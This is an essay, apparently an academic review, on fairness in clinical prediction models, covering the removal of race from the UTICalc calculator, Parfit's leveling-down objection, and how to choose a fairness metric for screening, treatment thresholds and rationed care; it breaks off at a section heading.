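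Some models in use adjust for race in a way that could help or harm patients. *Data augmentation for the generalizability and transportability of fairness* (2026) describes a score for the risk of dying in the hospital from heart failure, based on about 40,000 US patients admitted between 2005 and 2007. The score gives a Black patient a lower risk than an otherwise identical patient who is not Black. Hospitals rarely record a death wrongly, so ordinary label bias is unlikely, but the difference could still come from who was admitted or how ill they were on arrival. If so, a Black patient might get less intensive care than their actual risk warrants.

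### Removing race from a calculator for children's infections

UTICalc is a good test of whether removing race from a model helps patients, because its developers did so. Doctors use this online calculator to estimate the risk of a urinary tract infection in children under two who have a fever. These children can't give a urine sample on request, so doctors usually have to insert a catheter, which is uncomfortable. But an untreated infection can scar the kidneys.

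The 2018 version used race (Black or not), age, sex and circumcision status, temperature, and whether the fever had another likely source. It recommended a catheter at a risk of 2% or more. A second model added the urine results and recommended antibiotics at 5%. In 2022, the developers replaced race with the duration of the fever and history of urinary infection. According to *Reassessment of the Role of Race in Calculating the Risk* (2022), they aimed to find the factors for which race had been a proxy.

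Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*. The difference in sensitivity between Black and other children fell from 44 to 14 percentage points, a clear improvement in equal opportunity. But expected utility, their measure of how well the children fared, hardly changed: it fell from 0.9504 to 0.9499.

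They calculated expected utility with a decision tree:

1. The doctor decides whether to use a catheter. If not, the child gets no antibiotics, and an infected child has to come back.
2. If the doctor uses a catheter, the urine test comes back positive or negative. The tree has to predict this result from the child's other characteristics, because the doctor doesn't have it yet.
3. The doctor decides whether to give antibiotics.
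4. The child turns out to be infected or not. One infection in ten resists the antibiotics, and that child also has to return.

Each path ends in a cost in dollars, mostly for emergency visits. Anderson and colleagues subtract $1,117.50 from the cost, square the result, and rescale it so that the best outcome is 1 and the worst is 0. They chose $1,117.50 to make the tree indifferent about using a catheter at a 2% risk. Applying the formula to each path gives these utilities:

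| Path | Cost | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| No catheter, no infection | $900 | 0.996 |
| No catheter, infection | $1,804 | 0.642 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, no infection | $1,324 | 1.000 |
| Catheter, antibiotics, infection cured | $1,328 | 0.999 |
| Catheter, no antibiotics, infection | $2,228 | 0.007 |
| Catheter, antibiotics, resistant infection | $2,232 | 0.000 |

A needless catheter ranks as the best outcome in the table because of the squaring, since $900 is slightly further from $1,117.50 than $1,324 is. Few parents would agree with that ranking, and it means expected utility barely reflects the burden of extra catheters. The costs also meant that the decision tree always selected antibiotics without a test, so Anderson and colleagues had to remove that option.

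Yet catheters are where the two versions differ most.

| Change in advice when race was removed | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|
| From no catheter to catheter | 27 | 8 |
| From catheter to no catheter | 7 | 35 |
| No change | 78 | 137 |

The advice changed for 77 of 292 children (about a quarter). Overall, Black children got 20 more recommendations for a catheter and other children got 27 fewer. A measure that assigns almost no value to these changes can't show that they did no harm.

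The expected utilities are also calculated from each version's own predictions. A calculator that gave every child a risk of zero would appear to produce excellent results, because the tree would contain no infections. Anderson and colleagues repeated the comparison after recalibrating the scores and again found almost no difference. This supports their finding, but they had few infections for the recalibration. Counting the children's actual outcomes would be more convincing.

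### Does a non-significant difference mean equal benefit?

Expected utility was 0.0151 higher for Black children than for others under the 2018 version and 0.0068 higher under the 2022 version, which omits race. The estimated gap therefore shrank by more than half, but Anderson and colleagues conclude that removing race did not improve parity in expected utility, because the *p*-value for the change was 0.437.

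A large *p*-value means that chance could easily have produced the difference, but a real difference can also give a large *p*-value, especially in a small sample. The test set had 292 usable records, and the analysis repeatedly drew samples of only 100 from it, which makes the results about 1.7 times as noisy as samples of 292 would. The sensitivity gap for the 2018 version had a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, so each sample probably contained only a few infected Black children. The change in the utility gap was three times its reported standard deviation, which is hard to reconcile with the *p*-value of 0.437 because a change that large would normally give a far smaller one.

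To show equal benefit, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the whole confidence interval falls within that margin. The overall result might pass this test. The change of −0.0005 had a standard deviation of 0.0013, so a loss of more than about 0.003 is unlikely, if one accepts the utilities. The comparison between Black and other children is far less certain.

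Settling the matter would require a study with many more infections. In *Diagnosing Urinary Tract Infection in Young Febrile Children in the Emergency Department*, Kinlin, Gravel and colleagues (2026) calculated that they needed 118 infections just to test the race-free version's overall accuracy, but found 111 among the 2,561 children they enrolled. Doctors following the calculator at the 2% threshold would have tested 1,719 children and missed 4 infections, whereas doctors using their own judgment tested 1,157 and missed 2. The calculator's current version recommends testing only above 5% and discussing the decision with parents when the risk is between 2% and 5%, so the single 2% cutoff in the decision tree is also out of date.

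Other evidence suggests that Black children may have gained little from the change. *Racial differences in urine testing of febrile young children* found that doctors tested Black children less often, but that this was not associated with more missed diagnoses. Among the children tested, 2.4% of Black patients and 3.3% of white patients had an infection. In a summary for JournalFeed, Smith quotes the developers as expecting that removing race would increase testing of Black children by 18% without finding more infections. Sensitivity could still improve sharply in a small test set, because detecting one or two more infections would change it a lot. The 2022 version also added two predictors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

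### The case against race as a predictor, and the replies

Since 2019, medical societies have removed race from equations for lung function, kidney function, cardiovascular risk and vaginal birth after a cesarean. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) reports that at least 42 clinical calculators use race or ethnicity. Two societies refused to remove race from calculators for chest surgery and for fractures caused by osteoporosis. They judged that the loss of accuracy would disproportionately affect underserved groups and be unfair to them.

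*What is the general Welfare?* (2025) lists four common objections to using race: it is a social, not a biological, category; nobody has shown that it causes the illness; using it may worsen inequality; and many people find it offensive. The economist Charles Manski had answered these objections in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) and later work.

His reply to the first two is that prediction doesn't require biology or causation. If race helps to predict a disease, for whatever reason, patients get better decisions when doctors use it. This is a good answer to the claim that a social category can't belong in a risk model, since income and education are social too. But it leaves some practical problems unresolved. Smith asks how a calculator should classify a child with one Black parent. An association without a known cause also may not hold at another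 hospital. And including race in a calculator can mislead doctors about the body. *Disparities in Urine Testing Among Febrile Children in US Emergency Departments* objects that the old testing guideline implied that white girls' and Black boys' urinary tracts differ in their resistance to infection, which current evidence does not support.

The third objection has no general answer. Using ethnicity narrowed the health gap in the diabetes model, but in the clinic with missed diagnoses, using group membership would have kept treatment from the group that doctors had already neglected. In kidney medicine, one concern was that race-based estimates gave Black patients lower priority for transplants. Coots and colleagues add that including race in a model may encourage doctors to see racial differences as innate, or add to stigma. Net benefit doesn't count such harms. Where race adds only 2 per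 10,000, even a modest harm of this kind could outweigh the gain, but the harm would have to be much larger to do so for a group that would otherwise lose half of a model's benefit.

Removing race also involves an assumption about why groups differ. A lung function test compares the air a patient can breathe out with the amount expected from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The older equations set a lower expected value for Black patients, so doctors could mistake the effects of pollution or hazardous work for normal health. The new equations use one average for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that, for Black adults, the new expected value lies 62% of the way from the old Black value to the old white one. Using it amounts to attributing 62% of the gap to harmful exposures, but they cite an estimate that social conditions explain 26%.

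That estimate covers only the conditions researchers could measure, so the true share may be higher. The best argument for a common standard doesn't depend on the estimate. Several studies found that Black and white patients with the same measured lung volume had about the same risk of death, which suggests that doctors should treat the same volume as equally serious in both.

On the fourth objection, Manski knew of no research on how many Americans took offense, but surveys have since asked similar questions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi report that 75% of 994 adults in 43 countries were comfortable with a clinical calculator using race or ethnicity, and 88% were if their doctor explained the reason. In a US survey of 1,750 adults, 80% wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race. Of 66 lung specialists in the United States, however, only 9% recommended the race-specific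 equations.

Majority approval doesn't show whether a calculator treats a minority fairly, although the international survey recruited about equal numbers from ten racial and ethnic groups. Between 22% and 43% of respondents, depending on the calculator, did not see themselves in the racial categories offered. Respondents were even less happy with postal code, a common substitute for race, and only 47% were comfortable with a calculator that used theirs.

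## Whether equality that helps nobody is worth having

The original clinic equalized sensitivity by treating fewer people in group A. Group A lost benefit, and nobody in group B gained any. Anyone who thinks this was an improvement must believe either that equality is worth having for its own sake or that it brings some benefit the calculation left out.

### Parfit's objection

In *Equality or Priority?*, Parfit (1995) distinguished two kinds of egalitarian. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others, so they consider an outcome with less inequality better in that respect. Deontic egalitarians believe people sometimes have a duty to treat others equally, usually as a matter of justice, but they don't think inequality is bad in itself.

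Parfit's leveling-down objection applies to the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, the disappearance of inequality must be good in one way, however it comes about. Blinding everyone who can see would remove the inequality between sighted and blind people, so a telic egalitarian has to say that it would make the world better in one respect, even though no blind person would benefit. Parfit thought many people would find this impossible to believe.

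The same problem arises in diagnosis. Suppose a model screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for a cancer, and the two groups are equally well off in other ways. A hundred people in each group have the cancer, and the model detects it in 90 of the men and 80 of the women. The developers don't know how to improve the results for women, so they degrade the model for men until it detects only 80 of their cancers too. The number of false alarms stays the same. Ten more men now have an untreated cancer, and the model detects no more cancers in women. A telic egalitarian must say that this change was good in one respect.

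Few egalitarians would recommend equality that helps nobody. Most are pluralists, who also care about how well off people are and weigh that against equality. Parfit compares a population in which everyone is at level 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. A pluralist would normally prefer the second, but would prefer equality at 150 to a population with half at 101 and half at 200. In the cancer example, pluralists can say that ten missed cancers matter far more than closing the gap.

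Parfit accepts that pluralists avoid the bad recommendation, but he objects that they still count the closed gap as a point in favor, when there is nothing good about it. The philosopher Larry Temkin, whom he quotes, accepts this implication and believes that a world where only some people are blind is worse in one respect than a world where everyone is. Temkin adds that equality is not all that matters. Others reply that only a moral theory's overall verdicts need to be plausible. Parfit (2012) rejects this defense because a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse.

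A hospital doesn't have to settle this dispute, since Temkin and Parfit would both leave the men's results as they are. But a hard parity constraint gives equality more weight than either of them would, because no loss of benefit is large enough to override it. A training penalty is closer to the pluralist view, since the developer uses λ to decide how much performance to give up. Even so, λ is a weight on a statistic, and a developer can set it without deciding how many missed cancers a smaller gap is worth.

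### Strict equality by default

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that fairness researchers have adopted "strict egalitarianism by default". On their account, most of the field defines fairness as reducing the gaps between groups while keeping as much of the original accuracy as possible. Under this definition, closing a gap by making one group worse off is as fair as closing it by making the other better off. Few researchers set out to defend that position, and they came to it by choosing a convenient measure.

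The material harm of leveling down is easy to see in cancer screening, one of the examples Mittelstadt and colleagues use. They also describe relational harms, meaning damage to how people relate to one another, which include stigma, loss of solidarity, unequal concern and missed opportunities for substantive equality. Substantive equality means improving the position of disadvantaged people rather than matching two numbers. In the cancer example, the ten men could reasonably ask why the hospital cared so little about them. Some might blame women for the policy, although no woman gained from it. Once the hospital can report that the gap has closed, it has less reason to find out why it misses so many cancers in women.

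Mittelstadt and colleagues leave open the possibility that leveling down is sometimes justified. They look for justifications in theories of equality and equality law, and find that researchers don't currently measure or report what any of those justifications would require. The same is true of many of the experiments on health data. The harm is also more than theoretical. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, derived the best decision rules under various fairness constraints and identified cases in which a constraint made some subgroups significantly worse off.

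Their alternative is the minimum rate constraint, with the floor set by how much harm is acceptable. With a floor of 85% sensitivity in the cancer example, the developers would have to find five more cancers among the women. Making the model worse for men would not help them meet the floor. Mittelstadt and colleagues call this "levelling up", though whether the term fits depends on how the developers reach the floor.

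### A duty to treat groups alike

Defenders of parity can escape Parfit's objection by giving up the claim that equality makes outcomes better. One philosophical defense is that equal error rates are a duty. On this view, the hospital owes men and women decisions of the same quality, and it wrongs the women if it serves them worse. Its supporters don't have to say that ten more missed cancers made the world better in any respect.

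Deontic egalitarians only partly escape the objection, because they still have to say what the duty is. Parfit describes a version in which people who are worse off through no fault of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have the others brought down. On this attractive view, the women have a serious complaint against the hospital, but the hospital has no reason to make the model worse for men.

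In another version, equal treatment matters because it prevents favoritism. Parfit points out that if people plainly tried to distribute something equally and their procedure innocently failed, this version gives them no reason to correct the result. The fairness of a prediction model would then depend on how its developers behaved. If they collected as much data on women as on men, and worked as hard to reduce the model's errors for women as for men, a remaining gap is not an injustice on this view. Deontic egalitarians also generally see no injustice in an inequality that nobody can avoid, and a model's lower accuracy for a group whose disease is harder to detect may well be such an inequality.

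Defending leveling down therefore requires a stronger duty, one to equalize rates even when nobody showed favoritism and nobody gains. Such a duty is coherent, but it is hard to say to whom the hospital would owe it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* covers both comparative and non-comparative complaints about algorithms. A woman whose cancer the model missed might make the comparative complaint that it does better for men, or the non-comparative complaint that it misses too many cancers in women. Making the model worse for men would address the first complaint, but it would not improve her chance of survival.

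### The insult of worse service, and the pressure to improve it

Another defense of parity is that unequal service can harm people in ways other than misdiagnosis. Thomsen, in *Algorithmic Indirect Discrimination, Fairness and Harm*, imagines a hospital that diagnoses majority patients with a model and minority patients by flipping a coin. The coin will produce more errors, and if the practice became known, minority patients would also reasonably feel neglected and humiliated. Other people might take it as evidence that the two groups differ in some way that matters morally. Thomsen expects this to lead to stereotyping, lost trust, lower self-esteem and discrimination in other settings, and thinks a rule that never mentions group membership can have the same effects.

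These are real harms, but they support leveling down only if leveling down reduces them. They also don't show that equality is valuable in itself, because they are effects of inequality. Parfit makes the same point about similar arguments concerning self-respect.

The effect would have to be large. In the cancer example, the degraded model misses ten more cancers for every 1,000 men. Some women might avoid screening because they have heard that it works better for men. The model finds 80% of cancers in women, and one woman in ten has the disease, so 125 more women would have to attend to make up for the ten cancers missed in men, and they would have to come because they had learned that the hospital had made screening worse for men. Shared treatment may matter that much to some patients, but the insult of the coin flip seems to come mostly from neglect, and the hospital would still be neglecting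 the women.

Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider a more practical argument, that a parity rule may give developers an incentive to collect better data on the group for which the model performs worse. The loss would then be temporary, and a permanent improvement would follow.

Whether a parity rule helps patients by bringing a better model sooner depends on timing. Suppose the rule makes a hospital miss ten more cancers a year among men until a better model restores the men's results and finds ten more cancers a year among women. If that model takes two years to arrive, the rule has caused 20 missed cancers. The rule makes up for them only if the model would otherwise have arrived at least two years later.

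The incentive is also flawed if developers may satisfy the rule by worsening results for the better-served group, because that will often be cheaper than recruiting patients for a new study. A rule that required the gap to shrink and forbade worsening results for any group would push developers to improve results for the worse-served group, as supporters intend. The argument from incentives is therefore probably a better reason to prohibit leveling down than to defend it.

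### Judging a model by the harm it causes

Thomsen agrees that stigma and lost trust matter, but denies that there is any moral reason to satisfy a parity condition for its own sake. He writes about indirect discrimination, in which a rule that ignores group membership still disadvantages a group. He argues that such a rule is morally bad when, and because, it causes harm.

He tests three kinds of parity on a hospital that must tell malignant tumors from benign ones. Malignant tumors are normally fatal if untreated, and the treatment has severe side effects.

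- **Equal shares diagnosed.** This is demographic parity, and the familiar objection applies. If tumors are malignant in 50% of majority patients and 20% of minority patients, the hospital could equalize the shares only by misdiagnosing people.
- **Equal accuracy.** The model is right for 99% of majority patients and 95% of minority patients, and nobody can improve the 95%. The hospital could equalize accuracy only by misdiagnosing more majority patients.
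- **The same mix of errors.** Here untreated tumors kill majority patients but not minority patients. The model makes more false positives in the majority and more false negatives in the minority. To match the mix, the hospital would have to exchange false alarms for fatal misses among majority patients, and no minority patient would benefit.

Thomsen also doubts that egalitarians should want these kinds of parity. Egalitarians care about how people's whole lives go, and an error rate is a poor guide to that. In the original clinic, for example, group A was worse off despite its higher sensitivity, so equal opportunity widened the gap in subgroup net benefit. Even Temkin, who sees something good in leveling down, would have no reason to see any good in a wider gap.

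Instead of requiring parity, Thomsen asks what the developers could have done. If they could have made the model more accurate for the minority without making it less accurate for the majority, their failure to do so harms minority patients. If nothing could have made it more accurate for the minority, the model doesn't harm them in this way, although they still suffer from its mistakes. The question is harder when the model can help one group only by making the other worse off. Sometimes the number of people who lose out is fixed, as when a university has 100 places or a care program has too few, so changing the model changes only who loses out.

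Thomsen answers that the same bad decision can hurt some people more than others. A missed diagnosis may do more damage to a patient with little money and no regular doctor, so moving errors away from such patients reduces the total harm even if the number of errors stays the same. Minority groups are often more vulnerable because of past discrimination. The argument can therefore justify favoring a minority even if parity has no value.

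The weak point in this account is the idea of an unavoidable error. Thomsen allows that a shortage of training data can make a group's lower accuracy unavoidable, but the shortage usually results from someone's decision about which patients to study. If a hospital could have paid for 5,000 more scans of minority patients, the gap was avoidable at the time of that decision, even if it no longer was when the developers began work. The amount of harm under this account therefore depends on how far back one looks for alternatives.

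Thomsen's three cases also assume that everybody knows what the hospital could have done and how much harm each error does. Hospitals rarely know either, as Thomsen partly acknowledges when he says that developers work with imperfect information. Error rates are much easier to measure, so a gap between groups can be a useful sign of avoidable harm even if closing it has no value in itself. Thomsen himself concludes that if more equal treatment reduces stigma and similar harms, developers should pursue it until the harm from lost accuracy outweighs the gain.

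### Four principles and four models

A hospital can reject strict equality without having to maximize total benefit. In *Fairness in Machine Learning*, Binns (2017) asks whether fairness means giving everyone an equal probability of some benefit or minimizing harm to the least advantaged, and there are other possibilities.

Suppose a hospital can choose among four models that select patients for a limited number of follow-up appointments. Its two patient groups are the same size and would be equally well off without a model. The table gives invented benefits per 1,000 people, and each unit of benefit is worth the same to everyone.

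| | Group A | Group B | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100 | 30 | 130 | 70 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 45 | 125 | 35 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 50 | 110 | 10 |
| Model 4 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

Models 2 and 3 move some appointments from A to B. Model 4 is model 1 with A's results made worse on purpose.

Model 1 gives the greatest total benefit. Somebody who cares only about equality has to choose model 4, although both groups would do better under model 2 or model 3.

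Parfit himself proposes the Priority View, which holds that benefits matter more the worse off their recipients are. Unlike egalitarianism, it doesn't depend on how people compare with each other. Parfit gives the analogy of people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody were lower down. On this view, making the better-off group worse off does no good, so there is no reason to choose model 4.

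To apply the Priority View, the hospital has to decide how much extra weight to give benefits to the worse off. If each unit up to a level of 50 counts double, model 1 scores 210, model 2 scores 220, model 3 scores 210 and model 4 scores 120, so the hospital should choose model 2. Model 2 is best for any weight between 1⅓ and 4, model 1 for smaller weights and model 3 for larger ones. Parfit concedes that the view doesn't specify the weight and that people must use their judgment.

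Sufficiency is the principle that everyone should have enough. If enough means 50, only model 3 qualifies. If it means 40, models 2 and 3 both qualify, and the hospital can choose model 2 for its higher total. If it means 25, all four qualify, including the one that levels down. When several models qualify, the hospital needs a second principle to choose among them.

### How minimax fairness and minimum rates can fail

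If the hospital measures error as lost benefit on this common scale, minimax fairness also leads to model 3, because the worst-served group under model 3 gets 50. Minimax fairness rests on the moral idea that the people a model serves worst have first claim on any improvement. In effect it is the Priority View with unlimited weight on the worst-served group, so no gain to others, however large, can outweigh even a small loss to that group.

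Minimax fairness, which selects the model with the lowest error rate in its worst-off group, becomes a problem when one group's outcome is very hard to predict. Suppose one model has an error rate of 5% in group A and 40% in group B, and another has rates of 38% and 39%. Minimax fairness selects the second model. With 1,000 people in each group, that means 10 fewer errors in B and 330 more in A. Even a doctor who cared a great deal about group B might prefer the first model.

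If no model can reduce group B's error rate below 40%, a model with a 5% error rate in group A and one with a 40% error rate in group A tie under minimax fairness. The original clinic has a tie of this kind. Group B gets the smaller benefit, and that benefit is the same under the original rule and the equal opportunity rule, although group A does worse under the equal opportunity rule. Breaking ties in favor of the next-worst-served group rules out leveling down in such cases.

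Whether a policy satisfies minimax fairness also depends on how the clinic weighs different errors. If it counted a missed case and a needless treatment as equally bad, treating nobody would satisfy minimax fairness, because no other rule would produce fewer errors in group A.

Minimum rates rest on a more modest moral claim, that everyone is entitled to a certain standard of care. Checking whether a model meets that standard doesn't require comparing groups. But a minimum sensitivity can do as much damage as parity if the model can reach it only when the clinic treats people at lower risk. Suppose the original clinic had to find 90% of ill people in both groups. Its model would be no better at distinguishing ill people from healthy ones, so the clinic would have to treat people with a 5% risk, 100 of them per 1,000 in group A and 600 per 1,000 in group B. Group A's benefit would fall from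 93.75 to 75, and group B's from 25 to −87.5.

Both groups would be worse off, and group B would do worse than if the clinic treated nobody. Sensitivity would rise in each group, so someone who looked only at that rate would call this leveling up. Adding a limit on false positives would prevent the overtreatment, but there might then be no rule that meets both requirements, and the clinic would have to withdraw a model that was helping both groups. The floor works as Mittelstadt and colleagues intend only if developers can meet it by making better predictions, or if the original threshold was wrong.

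A floor can also be too low to have any effect. Thomsen's model with 99% accuracy in one group and 95% in the other would pass a 90% floor, and its developers would have no further reason to help the minority. It makes sense for a hospital to require that a model meet the floor before using it, and to keep looking for improvements that leave no other group worse off.

### What would justify leveling down in medicine

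These arguments show what defenders of leveling down would have to establish before a hospital lowered a model's sensitivity for one group to match its sensitivity for another, even though they don't prove that leveling down is always wrong.

They would need good evidence that nobody could improve the weaker group's results instead. To get it, they would have to try better data, a more reliable test, recalibration and a different threshold, and consider whether doctors should review cases where the model does badly. They would also have to measure the harm to each group from missed diagnoses, needless treatments and worse later health.

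Anyone who defends making care worse for some patients to achieve equality would have to identify who gains, and how much. Citing "fairness" isn't enough unless one accepts the telic view that inequality is bad in itself, and even a telic egalitarian would have to explain why the equality outweighs the harm. If the expected gain is greater trust, somebody should ask patients in the worse-served group whether they want the hospital to degrade other people's care, and check whether more of them attend afterward. The studies of bias reduction that Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed provide no such evidence.

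If the expected gain is faster development, the hospital needs a deadline for the better model and a commitment to restore the old results if it isn't ready by then. The hospital should also compare leveling down with less harmful ways of applying the same pressure, such as publishing the gap, withholding part of the developer's payment or funding a study of the group with weaker results.

The case for equality that helps nobody would be easiest to make where the loss is small and reversible, as when a less accurate model only delays some routine appointments by a day. A missed cancer is a serious and irreversible loss, and the patients who suffer it may die before a better model is available.

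## Which definition suits which clinical task

A hospital that refuses to worsen care just to equalize a fairness metric between groups still has to choose which metrics to check. In *A translational perspective towards clinical AI fairness*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023) criticized reviews of fairness metrics for comparing them without giving practical advice on choosing one for a clinical need. Several guides now offer such advice, usually starting from the decision that the model's score informs.

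Five questions separate one clinical task from another:

1. What happens to the patients whom the model flags? They might get a phone call, a drug or an operation.
2. Which error does the patient more harm, a missed case or a false alarm?
3. Is there room for everyone above the threshold?
4. Does a guideline fix the threshold? If so, a score has to mean the same risk in every group.
5. Do the records capture the outcome equally well in every group?

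The suitable fairness definition can differ between uses of a single tool. Danish doctors judge the size of a fetus against growth charts based on Scandinavian data. As Chakradeo and colleagues explain, a healthy fetus of Southeast Asian descent may count as too small on these charts, which leads to extra scans and worry. The charts can also make a fetus that is large for its group look normal. The doctor then has no reason to refer the mother for a diabetes test, although Southeast Asian women have a higher risk of diabetes in pregnancy. So these women get too many false alarms when doctors use the charts to find small fetuses, and too many missed cases when doctors use them to decide who needs a diabetes test.

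### Shared interests and competing claims

For all five, Paulus and Kent also ask whether the patient and the doctor want the same thing from the prediction. When they are deciding about a statin, neither gains from a score that is too high or too low, because both want an accurate one so that they can weigh the drug's benefits against its harms. Paulus and Kent call such a decision "non-polar".

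A decision is "polar" if one end of the score range is always better for the patient. Someone who needs a donated organ, an intensive care bed or a place in a disease management program wants a high score, because there are too few of these for everyone who could benefit. Someone whom the authorities might quarantine, investigate for child abuse or commit to a psychiatric hospital wants a low score.

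Paulus and Kent think that fairness, in the strict sense, is about settling conflicting claims. They therefore think criteria such as equal error rates matter only for polar decisions, where people's claims conflict. For non-polar decisions, they require only an unbiased model, one that predicts accurately in every group and whose label means the same thing in each. This fits the original clinic, where everyone above the threshold could get treatment and requiring equal error rates only reduced the benefit.

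They make a similar distinction for race, which they would include in a non-polar model if it improves predictions. But a bank may not use race to decide on loans, even if it helps predict default, and they presume a similar principle applies to rationing care. They describe two ways of making a polar decision fairer. The hospital can restrict the inputs to well-established causes of the outcome, leaving out race and anything that is only a proxy for it. Or it can leave the inputs unchanged, check who gets the benefit, and adjust the result.

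Restricting a model's inputs works best when the cause of a difference in risk between groups is known. The index that US transplant services use to rate donated kidneys predicts more failures for kidneys from Black donors, so fewer of those kidneys qualify. Liu and colleagues report that genetic factors may explain the difference, and recommend using those factors instead of race. When the cause is unknown, restricting the inputs can reduce the benefit to patients. Coots and colleagues found that using race added far more benefit for Black patients when statins were rationed. If the original risk model was right, Paulus and Kent's rule would exclude race in the situation where doing so harms Black patients most.

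The same prediction can also inform both polar and non-polar decisions. Paulus and Kent acknowledge that doctors use the same estimate of kidney function to choose a drug dose, which is non-polar, and to rank patients for a transplant, which is polar. And any non-polar decision becomes polar when there isn't enough of the treatment for everyone.

### One score in three uses

The original clinic's scores show how much the model's use matters. In group A, 500 people have a 5% risk, 300 have a 25% risk and 200 have a 50% risk. In group B, 800 people have a 5% risk, 160 have a 25% risk and 40 have a 50% risk.

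Suppose the clinic first uses the scores to offer a cheap, harmless test to anyone with a risk of at least 3%. Everybody qualifies, so sensitivity and the false positive rate are both 100% in each group, and demographic parity holds. Only the positive predictive value differs, at 20% and 10%, because it equals the prevalence in each group. Debating fairness metrics would be a waste of time here. The clinic should find out whether people in both groups come for the test and whether it works equally well for them.

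The second use is deciding who gets the treatment discussed earlier, which is worth having at a risk of 20% or more. Using that threshold for everyone gives each group the most benefit. The important check is whether patients with a score of 20% have a 20% risk in both groups.

In the third use, the clinic has 240 places in a care program for its 2,000 patients.

| Rule for the 240 places | Places, A / B | Ill people reached, A / B | Ill people reached, total |
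|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk first | 200 / 40 | 100 / 20 | 120 |
| Equal opportunity | 140 / 100 | 70 / 35 | 105 |
| Demographic parity | 120 / 120 | 60 / 40 | 100 |

Ranking by risk fills the program with the 240 people who have a 50% risk. The program then reaches half of the ill people in group A but only a fifth of those in group B. To reach 35% of the ill people in each group, the clinic would have to move 60 places from people in A with a 50% risk to people in B with a 25% risk, which would reach 30 fewer ill people in A and 15 more in B. Demographic parity would move 80 places, reaching 40 fewer ill people in A and 20 more in B.

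Some people gain, so this isn't leveling down. The gain is worth the loss only if reaching an ill person in B matters at least twice as much as reaching one in A. That is hard to argue if B is simply the healthier group, but easier if its members have no other source of care.

### Screening for serious, treatable disease

When a missed case could be fatal and the next step is a cheap test, sensitivity is the natural measure, with a minimum such as 90% for every group. In *What makes clinical machine learning fair?*, Hoche, Mineeva and colleagues (2025) consider extra false alarms more acceptable than extra missed cases for conditions that need immediate action. Their example is a model that warns intensive care staff of circulatory failure up to 12 hours ahead and makes a new prediction every five minutes.

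A model can reach any sensitivity by raising enough alarms, but staff who hear too many start to ignore them. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, therefore compare missed cases at a fixed alarm rate when they discuss sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They cite an estimate that each hour of delay before effective treatment for septic shock is associated with a fall in survival of about 7.6%.

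With the same score and the same patients, either group can look neglected, depending on whether the hospital fixes the alarm rate for the whole ward or for each group. With one 20% threshold, the original clinic's score has a sensitivity of 87.5% in group A and 60% in group B, so B looks neglected. If the clinic instead flags the 20% of each group with the highest scores, sensitivity falls to 50% in A and stays at 60% in B, so A looks neglected.

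Sensitivity is also an incomplete measure when a positive prediction leads to an unpleasant test. UTICalc, the calculator for urinary infections in young children, is designed for a sensitivity of at least 95%, which is why Anderson and colleagues judged its predictions by equal opportunity. But its specificity at the 2% threshold is only about 35%. About 7% of feverish children under two who come to emergency departments have an infection. Of 1,000 such children, the calculator would find about 67 of the 70 infections and recommend a catheter for about 605 children who have none, or about nine unnecessary catheters for each infection found. A hospital should at least check each group's false positive rate as well as its sensitivity.

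Requiring a minimum sensitivity can also do harm if the clinic can reach it only by treating people whose risk is too low to justify treatment. It is also hard to verify that a model meets the minimum. In simulations by Roy and colleagues, a comparison of two groups of 8,000 patients each had only a 73% chance of detecting a five-point gap in error rates.

Finally, a model's sensitivity is measured only on the people it scores. Liu and colleagues describe studies of breast cancer in Singapore in which Malay women had worse outcomes than women of other ethnic groups. Further investigation found that, for cultural reasons, Malay women were more hesitant to seek examinations and treatment, so doctors diagnosed their cancers later. Adjusting a model until it performed equally well for Malay women would not shorten that delay, and the adjusted figures might hide it.

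### Treatment thresholds and risks that doctors discuss with patients

If a guideline ties treatment to a level of risk, the right fairness definition is calibration within groups, especially near the treatment threshold. The statin experiments showed that without it, patients in different groups get the same drug at very different levels of risk. The same reasoning applies to simpler rules, such as a single starting age for screening, which can look neutral even when the risk at that age differs between groups. Chakradeo and colleagues cite US research which found that mammograms would have to start ten years earlier for Black women than for white women to achieve similar detection rates.

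Calibration matters even more when the number itself is the product. Intensive care doctors use predicted risks of death to decide on closer monitoring and to talk with families about the aims of treatment. A family that hears "80%" will think differently from one that hears "50%". Roy and colleagues choose calibration for this task, and they warn against relying on an average. A model can be right on average and badly wrong at high risks, so they also calculate the largest error in any range of scores:

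maximum calibration error = max over score ranges of |observed rate − average score|

In the artificial data, the maximum calibration error was about 34 percentage points in a typical group, roughly five times the average error. Some of that difference is probably due to chance, because the maximum tends to come from a risk range with very few patients. Still, a doctor who discusses a high risk of death needs to know about errors at high predicted risks, even if most patients are at low risk.

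Researchers don't often check calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of fairness research in medicine, counted 184 uses of performance measures such as accuracy, true positive rate and false positive rate, but only nine that considered calibration.

Calibration has two weaknesses in these tasks. The familiar one is that a calibrated score can leave out information, so the hospital also has to check how well the score ranks patients. The other is that a score can match the recorded outcomes perfectly when those outcomes are the wrong target. Paulus and Kent give the example of models that predict whether further intensive care is futile. These models should predict death despite good care, but the records show only whether patients died. Some hospitals treat very ill patients less aggressively or provide worse care, so more of their patients die. A model trained on data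 from many hospitals may then predict that patients like theirs have little chance of survival. If doctors withdraw treatment earlier as a result, more of those patients will die, and the records will appear to confirm the prediction.

### Invasive and coercive interventions

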